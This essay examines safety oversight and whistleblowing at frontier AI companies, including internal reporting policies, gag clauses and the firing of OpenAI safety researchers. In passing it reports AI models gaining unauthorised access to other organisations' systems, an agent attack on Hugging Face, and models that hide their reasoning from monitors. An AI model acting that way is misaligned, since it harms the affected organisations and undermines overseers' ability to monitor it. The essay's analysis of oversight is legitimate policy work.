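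Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, so Meta's directors had reason to ask questions. Their oversight is especially hard to observe, because if Zuckerberg delays a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the board he chairs influenced him.

### What can outsiders infer from silence?

Boards meet in private and rarely publish their minutes, so it is hard to tell from public records whether a board has influenced safety decisions or never asks about safety. A director can persuade the chief executive to wait two weeks without having to tell anyone else. Executives may also postpone a launch because they expect the board to object, even if the board does nothing.

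Kolter's testimony revealed that the SSC had asked for a delay at least once, which public announcements had not shown. This became public only because Elon Musk had sued over a different matter. Most boards have never had to answer such questions in open court, so public announcements may not show whether they have asked for delays.

If board interventions on safety rarely become public, hearing of none is only weak evidence that none happened. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's board intervenes on safety, and a 10% chance that the public would hear about it if it did. If they hear nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 47%. If the public had a 90% chance of hearing about an intervention, they should lower it to about 9%. It therefore matters whether anyone had a duty or a strong reason to speak.

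OpenAI's silence about the months before the breach is more informative than silence about an ordinary launch at Anthropic, Google or Meta. The company published a detailed technical report in August, but Not For Private Gain, which cites the report, could not tell whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had known about the earlier failures. If the committee had raised the alarm in June, OpenAI would have had some reason to mention it as a sign that its oversight worked.

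That does not prove the committee knew nothing. OpenAI was facing investigations, and its lawyers may have advised it to say as little as possible about who knew what. If the committee warned executives and they ignored it, the company would have had an even stronger reason to keep quiet. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt, without revealing anything technical, by publishing the dates when it told the SSC about each incident and any dates when the committee asked for a delay.

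## What happens when an employee reports a concern internally?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act only on problems that someone brings to it. In May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed unexpected contact between test agents. If an engineer on that team had thought colleagues were taking it too lightly, the engineer could have used OpenAI's written procedure for such cases, but several people would have handled the report before any director saw it.

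### One report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published on January 12, applies to employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors must go to their own employer first if the matter is not urgent and doesn't involve OpenAI's employees. The main text does not mention former employees, though an appendix for the European Union covers them. People who report a concern must reasonably believe that something is wrong, but they don't have to be right. They lose protection only if they know the report is false or misleading.

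The engineer would first have to work out whether this was a misconduct concern or an AI safety concern, because OpenAI handles the two differently. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, for example through fraud, harassment or intentionally violating the rules on AI safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include weak monitoring, gaps in the launch process and failure to comply with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

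Unexpected contact between agents would probably count as a safety concern. A breach of the Preparedness Framework is harder to classify, because under SB 53 it could also be illegal and therefore misconduct. OpenAI does not explain who classifies such cases.

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal department, security investigators or the Compliance team. For safety concerns, OpenAI prefers that employees first talk to colleagues in the ordinary way, because judging such concerns takes a lot of background knowledge. An employee who finds this uncomfortable or useless can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

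The Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can use it to ask the writer questions without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that might identify them. The content of a report could still identify the engineer. If only five people had seen the agents' messages, a report detailed enough to be convincing would show that one of those five wrote it.

OpenAI's procedure for misconduct reports is fairly thorough. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, except in extenuating circumstances. In cases such as harassment or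 retaliation, OpenAI may also contact them 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. It may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

The engineer's safety concern would get only a review, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. Compliance would discuss the concern with people who know the subject and ask whether the right decision-makers had enough information. It could conclude that the appropriate people were already dealing with a business or policy decision, and take no further action. It could also pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. The engineer would learn when the review had ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for the review and promises to communicate outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

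OpenAI's policy has no faster route for urgent risks. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders advised that the cybersecurity evaluation behind some suspicious activity could continue. If someone had challenged that advice the same day, and OpenAI had treated the challenge as a report of misconduct, an update two weeks after the attack could still have met the policy's 30-day limit. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI used the procedure in those months.

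### What OpenAI changed, and what critics still want

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long, while the new version is 13. Employees could take concerns to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. They could report a violation of the safety rules as misconduct, but OpenAI treated objections to a launch or a research plan as business disagreements. It referred these to the team responsible for the subject, so the people who had planned a launch could be the ones who received objections to it. The policy set no deadlines, and OpenAI decided case by case whether to give the employee any feedback.

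The 2026 version is better in most respects. It recognises safety concerns that involve no violation, puts Compliance in charge of tracking them and adds deadlines for misconduct cases. It is weaker in that it drops OpenAI's 2024 ban on staff trying to find out who made an anonymous report. It also no longer describes a process for sending certain kinds of complaint directly to the Audit Committee, and OpenAI now says only that it may notify the committee.

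The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin to support insiders at AI companies, has assessed both versions. It compared the 2024 text with the EU's Whistleblowing Directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation (AIWI, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). The specialists who contributed to and reviewed the analysis included an employment lawyer and Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor who helped lead work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. AIWI then sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders and discussed them with the company.

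OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so it is hard to know how much they influenced the changes. In a preliminary review, AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. That judgment may be slightly generous on safety, because one of those three concerned the lack of deadlines, and the new deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

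AIWI's main remaining objections concern the company's power over employees who report. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may therefore give them no rights enforceable in court beyond those already in statute. OpenAI also does not say how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and senior executives. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal or take the matter directly to the SSC. OpenAI promises only reporters in the EU that it will get their consent before revealing their identity more widely, except where the law requires disclosure.

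AIWI also found that the policy leaves out some steps SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may take these steps in practice, but employees deciding whether to report can rely only on what they have been told.

### One report at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published a much narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

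An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach can report it anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. Research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem to be allowed to use it. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

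Because Amodei is a director, at least one board member would learn of a complaint about the officer. But she is also a senior manager and co-founder. She and Kaplan both have large stakes in the company, and news of a serious breach could lower its share price. Either might handle a report honestly and well. The outside tool hides who wrote the report, but the report still goes to someone who isn't independent of the company.

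The narrow scope could also confuse someone with an urgent concern. Anthropic's transparency page lists three channels for AI safety: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous channel for violations of the RSP. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Cyberattacks fall under the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53. An employee worried about the misconfigured cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 might therefore have struggled to tell whether the anonymous channel applied.

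What counts as a breach also changes when Anthropic revises its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, criticised Anthropic for retreating in version 3.0 from its commitments to pause. If Anthropic now carried on in a situation where the old version required a pause, an employee could still object, but could no longer say the company had broken its current framework.

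### Publishing the policy and publishing the results

AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with support from more than 35 signatories. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one company, which it does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

*AI Companies*, the open call of AIWI's campaign, distinguishes two useful levels of transparency above Level 0, where a company only says it has a policy. At Level 1, the company publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to tell who can report, who investigates and what protection people get. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports received and resolved, the share that were anonymous, how many people complained of retaliation and how many left after reporting.

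OpenAI reached Level 1 in October 2024, and Anthropic followed in December 2025, at least for breaches of its safety framework. No frontier AI company is known to have reached Level 2. Anthropic has come closest by promising to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and it once shared some information about use of the channel in a review with METR. AIWI says Anthropic would become the first AI company at Level 2 if it published such information regularly.

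A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% already published statistics on whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports. A low number of reports could mean that a company has few problems or that its employees are afraid to report them. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the reports themselves may not explain the difference. Still, a high number of reports would not necessarily mean that a company has a bad record.

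### Scores, and what is known of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10. It uses 29 items in five areas: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, management of the system and provisions specific to AI. The items come mostly from international standards and the EU directive. A company gets 0 for an item if the institute has no information about it. The institute also scored these five companies in its December 2025 edition, which it compiled before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published one.

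| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The top three are too close for their order to mean much, especially since some of the scores don't match the policies. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to regulators and other outside bodies, although the policy protects reports to any government agency and mentions California's hotline for catastrophic safety issues. Changing both scores to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 6.1 and put it first. Other companies' scores may contain similar errors.

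Meta's score more than doubled, and its score for AI-specific provisions rose from 0 to 8. Much of the improvement probably came from Meta's answers to the institute's 2026 survey, since the institute gives no credit for protections it can't see and the earlier edition included no survey answers from Meta. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Meta's employees became safer.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy of Meta's main policy, the "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" mentioned in the company's code of conduct. The code itself describes reporting channels and investigations and forbids retaliation. Meta also has its own integrity line.

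Google's public code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff, lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind described procedures that look stronger than OpenAI's. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that people can go to the board, company leaders or outside regulators if it misses those deadlines. The more detailed rules are internal, so outsiders can't compare them with these answers. The institute gave Google 0 for prompt acknowledgement in both editions, which suggests that it wasn't persuaded or that it overlooked the answer.

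xAI has the weakest known arrangements of the three. It told the institute in 2025 that it had a non-public policy, which the compliance and legal department oversees. The policy explicitly covered violations of law but not breaches of xAI's safety framework or other credible safety concerns. Employees could report anonymously, but the policy specified no technical measures to protect their identity and no deadlines. The 2026 index relies on the same survey answers, so xAI may have improved its policy since then without the score reflecting it.

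### What makes an internal channel work

Internal reports should go to someone who has little to lose by confirming them. Critics therefore objected to how many reports OpenAI's legal team handled under the 2024 policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the same lawyers would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. A lawyer who owes loyalty to the company may see a report mainly as a legal risk to contain. A compliance team is a better choice, as long as the executives it may have to investigate can't control its budget or dismiss its head.

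Feedback matters because an engineer who hears nothing for two months can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem, rejected the concern or lost the report. Some people will then give up, and others will go to a regulator or a journalist. Even an unwelcome answer can help if it includes reasons, because the engineer may know a fact the reviewers missed.

A route to the board matters most when the concern is about a decision by senior executives, since everyone else who might review the report works for them. An OpenAI employee got around this problem by telling a director about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI could make such reports easier by letting staff write directly to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two members of the Safety and Security Committee who don't sit on the company's own board.

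There is a reasonable case for having Compliance filter reports first. Many safety concerns are disagreements between competent people, and SSC members, who have limited time, might miss the serious ones if they received them all. But a filter that management controls can also remove the reports directors most need to see. One solution would be to send the SSC a monthly list briefly describing every safety concern, including those Compliance did not escalate, so that members could ask about any that looked important.

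Companies can easily claim in writing that their internal investigations are independent. In 2025, all four leading US companies that answered the institute's question about this chose the most favourable option, saying that their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval. xAI gave the same answer as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, although its overall score was about a fifth of theirs.

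Employees may also know little about the policy or doubt that it will protect them. AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders don't know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A manager can leave someone out of meetings or give them dull work without obviously breaking a rule against retaliation. AIWI doesn't report how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, so this evidence can't show how common such fears are.

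Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggest that some fear is justified. AIWI reports that about 75% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had done so. If both groups were typical of whistleblowers, reporting internally first would make retaliation about six times as likely. The groups probably aren't typical, because the SEC gives awards only for successful tips, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern.

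The Future of Life Institute assesses reporting culture separately from policy, using evidence such as dismissals, gag clauses and leaks. It considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

OpenAI could provide better evidence about its own channel without identifying anyone. For the more than 80 incidents cited in California's complaint, it could publish how many related concerns employees raised through Compliance or the Integrity Line, and how many of those reached the SSC. If employees had raised none, outsiders would have reason to ask whether ordinary discussion had resolved the concerns or people had been afraid to report them. If employees had raised dozens and the SSC had seen none, the fault would be in how the company decides which concerns to pass on to the committee.

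## What keeps employees from speaking to outsiders?

An employee who gets no useful answer inside a frontier AI company can still talk to a regulator, a journalist or an outside researcher. Contracts, money and the fear of dismissal all discourage this, even if the company never takes action against anyone. Suppose an engineer expects to receive $2 million in shares over the next few years and thinks there is a 5% chance she would be fired for talking to a journalist. On average, talking would cost her $100,000 in shares, plus some salary. Nearly all the benefit of a safer model would go to other people, so she might well stay silent about something serious.

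### OpenAI's exit agreement

Almost every technology company makes its staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal secrets. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism, even if it is true and based entirely on public facts. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can still say that her former employer neglects safety, as long as she reveals nothing confidential.

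Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause and threatened to take away their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance research, resigned that April because he no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he says the paperwork would have stopped him from ever criticising OpenAI, and that he stood to lose his equity within 60 days if he didn't sign. The *New York Times* valued it at about $1.7 million. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

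Companies often pay departing staff extra in return for silence, and those who refuse lose nothing they already had. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. *Vox* reported that OpenAI warned departing staff that it could also impose a milder penalty by excluding them from future share sales, which were generally their only chance to sell. According to *Vox*, the agreement to stay silent forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

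Altman replied on X on May 18, 2024, the day after *Vox* first reported the agreement. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. *Vox* then published more documents, including the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that held employees' equity. Altman had signed these papers, which gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel the equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner.

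Altman's signature means that he approved terms he later said he knew nothing about. It doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause. Kokotajlo found it concerning that leaders who had signed off on the policy claimed to be unaware of it.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and said it would release former employees from theirs, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had told people only that it did not "intend to enforce" the old clauses, which is a weaker commitment than cancelling them. If Altman was right that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, people had kept quiet for fear of a penalty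 the company never imposed.

A stock-market listing eases one financial pressure to stay silent, because former employees no longer need the company's help to sell their shares. But it gives staff another reason to keep quiet, since a public warning about safety could lower the price of their own shares. Anthropic employees held an average of about $44 million in shares when the company listed, though individual amounts must vary enormously.

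### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4, 2024. They argued that companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much, in their view, because it concentrates on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

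- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding vested pay or shares
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

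The fourth demand, the controversial one, was that employees should remain free to go to the public until their company had the anonymous process. The signatories accepted that employees should use that process first once it existed, and that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that this would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, which could itself be dangerous. He said that leaders of AI companies had long allowed staff to worry about catastrophe in public, on the sole condition that they didn't share confidential information, and that the letter endangered this trust. Achiam exaggerated somewhat, because the letter would protect disclosure only after other processes had failed. But employees would usually decide for themselves whether those processes had failed, so his objection still has force.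 Mowshowitz, who was otherwise sympathetic to the letter, also thought the fourth demand was "asking a lot".

Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about. People with something to warn about may have been the least willing to sign openly.

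Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details, but acknowledged that the contracts might explain why. Kokotajlo's one specific claim in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed the unapproved test in India, which made the claim more credible.

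### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later, it emerged that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had signed an even broader promise. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on October 21, 2026 that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports that employers cannot legally punish workers for making. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch had complained about the clause in a formal disclosure in September, and nothing changed.

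After Liguori's interview, colleagues checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. The *Washington Post* reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two employees, who would speak only anonymously.

On October 30, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who left. On November 3, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticism would end when they left. New employees still can't disparage Google while they work there.

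Existing staff have only the promise of non-enforcement. Google did not say whether it would amend their contracts, and it has announced no such change since. The promise gives them some protection, because Google would look very bad if it sued a former researcher after making it, and might struggle in court. But the clause is still in place, and a later executive might decide to enforce it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that employees told the *Post* they wanted Google to remove the clause altogether.

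British law cancels any contract term that would stop a protected disclosure, so Google probably could not have used the clause against someone who reported a crime or a danger to health and safety. One employee concluded that its purpose must be to "basically intimidate people", a remark that Wilkins (2026) also discusses in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Lawyers may instead have copied a standard clause that nobody at DeepMind thought about much. Either way, the clause would deter a cautious employee, because few people want to find out in court whether their contract is valid. Much legitimate criticism also falls outside the legal protection. For example, someone who thinks Google shouldn't sell AI to armies may have no wrongdoing or danger to report.

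Google said that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. Kirsch had done something close to that in September, but the company changed its position only after he and Liguori publicly broke the terms of their agreements.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI had removed its exit clause by 2026, and its staff criticised the company openly. Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety there, once posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

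All three had worked on ways to check what AI models are doing. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI's safety staff, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that Wang co-wrote. It was about chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. People can read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to do something it shouldn't, and the paper urged companies to preserve that ability.

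The events behind the dismissals began in the summer of 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some people at AI companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building them. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sending him a copy.

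Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to keep outsiders away from intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. He says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack workspace and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

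On September 1, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article confused. Within weeks, the company was investigating who had leaked the information behind it. Security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see messages exchanged with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

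#### The reasons they say they heard

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He understood this to mean the way he had communicated with METR, and he says communicating with METR was his job. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

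Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but doesn't claim anyone told him so.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and says she asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

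#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said, on October 1, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On October 9 it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not link this to METR or Hugging Face.

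An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that Wang's access to the mailbox was not in itself the problem. OpenAI may therefore object to something Wang did with the access, though Wang says she shared nothing.

#### The researchers' letter

On October 8, the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They deny being the source of the leak and say they do not know who was. They point out that the article hurt their own efforts to persuade companies to agree on limits together. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to *The Information*. The researchers had heard a rumour that one of them had shared a memo meant for the board, and they say OpenAI never raised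 it with them.

Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak did his best to follow the rules as they stood. The group asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and tell staff clearly how they may work with outsiders. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with these recommendations.

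#### How strong is each side's case?

Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, whether it found the source of the leak, or whether the Safety and Security Committee looked into the dismissals. The company may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence, and it may not want to draw attention to whatever secret was involved. Neither reason explains why OpenAI would not give the researchers a written explanation, which they say they never received.

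OpenAI's claim that it did not fire people for speaking out has some support. The researchers mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for slower AI development, so the company had many other critics to choose from if it had wanted to punish them. An employer investigating a leak also has good reason to worry about disappearing messages, because they remove evidence that could show whether someone broke the rules. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is also plausible, but using them left him without a record that might have cleared him.

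On the other side, OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and he had recently argued for giving METR more access. Balesni says that his superiors knew about his outside contacts. It would be troubling if OpenAI dismissed people for using the wrong app for contacts it had approved. Both accounts could also be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that many colleagues break, and managers may have enforced it strictly because these three had become inconvenient. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated other employees who discuss work on Signal.

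By early December, OpenAI had published no fuller explanation, and no lawsuit by the three had become public. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three commented on the company's November programme for outside evaluators and saw it as a retreat from Altman's September promise to give evaluators access like that of employees. Balesni said that during his last week at OpenAI he had heard evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why the evaluators needed to negotiate at all.

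### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling very advanced AI, in April 2024. By his account, he had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's model weights and research secrets, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. He also says that when he was fired, he was told the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

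OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Several months earlier, he had sent outside researchers a document of safety ideas, and he says he removed the confidential parts first. When he asked what was secret in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming with investigators. In July 2024 a company spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims, including his description of its security.

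OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have received shares worth nearly $1 million. He says the company offered him the shares if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused.

In early 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to CNN's account of the *Journal*'s reporting, the company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

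Her case differs from the others in that the accusation arose from the ordinary work of managing people, and the dispute was over a product decision rather than information that had left the company. Still, OpenAI has now dismissed five people who had pressed it on safety or security, each time giving a different reason that outsiders could not check. Companies sometimes have to fire critics for unrelated reasons, but an employee deciding whether to become a critic will still notice the pattern.

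Employees can also face pressure short of dismissal. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and he described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish on the subject.

### Why companies guard their secrets

A description of how a new model works can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a hostile government could use it to build the same model with fewer safeguards. Aschenbrenner himself argued in his memo that OpenAI should protect such information better. Nobody can take the information back once it has leaked. An engineer may also misjudge what is safe to share, because a harmless-looking detail can confirm something a rival already suspects.

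OpenAI has alleged one instance of this danger. In a court filing on November 27, 2026, it accused Apple of rehiring a man who had left OpenAI after six months with documents about an unreleased device and other hardware plans. No court has ruled on the claim, and Apple did not immediately comment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. In the same filing, OpenAI criticised Apple for using access to former employees' personal devices to "monitor and ensnare" them. OpenAI's request that current employees unlock their phones was different, but its lawyers evidently understand why people resent such checks.

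Anthropic sets a similar limit. It tells employees to share information with METR but excludes model architectures, the basic designs of its models, because it considers the risk of leaks high. Even a company that wanted as much outside scrutiny as possible would probably bar staff from discussing a few things.

There is also a safety argument for confidentiality. If executives can't trust staff with secrets, they will tell fewer people, and a problem may go unnoticed because nobody qualified to spot it was included. Achiam's complaint about the "Right to Warn" letter rests partly on this worry.

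These are good reasons to stop employees from deciding individually what to reveal. They don't justify a lifetime ban on criticism, since someone can criticise a company without revealing how its models work. They are also weaker when employees are speaking to an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement. METR's staff can do little good if they hear only what executives choose to tell them.

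Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next "without being told why", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But fear would be a reasonable response to what staff know, and people who can't tell which contacts are forbidden tend to avoid some that are allowed.

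### Rules for talking to evaluators

The three researchers asked for clear rules, and their case suggests what the rules should cover. A company could let staff discuss anything relevant to an evaluation except subjects on a short written list, such as unreleased model designs. It could also name the permitted channels. If OpenAI does not want staff to use Signal, or wants them to keep every message, it should tell them before an investigation begins and provide a secure alternative that is just as convenient.

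Staff also need someone to ask whether they may share a particular document. A named person could answer in writing within a day. If Balesni's account is right, written approval for his proposal would have settled much of the argument about it. The person answering should not report to whoever runs the project under evaluation, because that manager may have something to hide.

Employees will sometimes share information through the wrong channel, particularly in an emergency like the one after the attack on Hugging Face. The rules should distinguish between an employee who does this in good faith, who might deserve a warning, and one who secretly passes designs to a competitor. Before a company dismisses anyone for sharing information with an evaluator, it could give them the accusation in writing, let them reply, and have a director who is independent of management review the case. At OpenAI,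 Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could conduct the review. The company would not have to publish any secrets, and colleagues would have more reason to believe the dismissal was fair.

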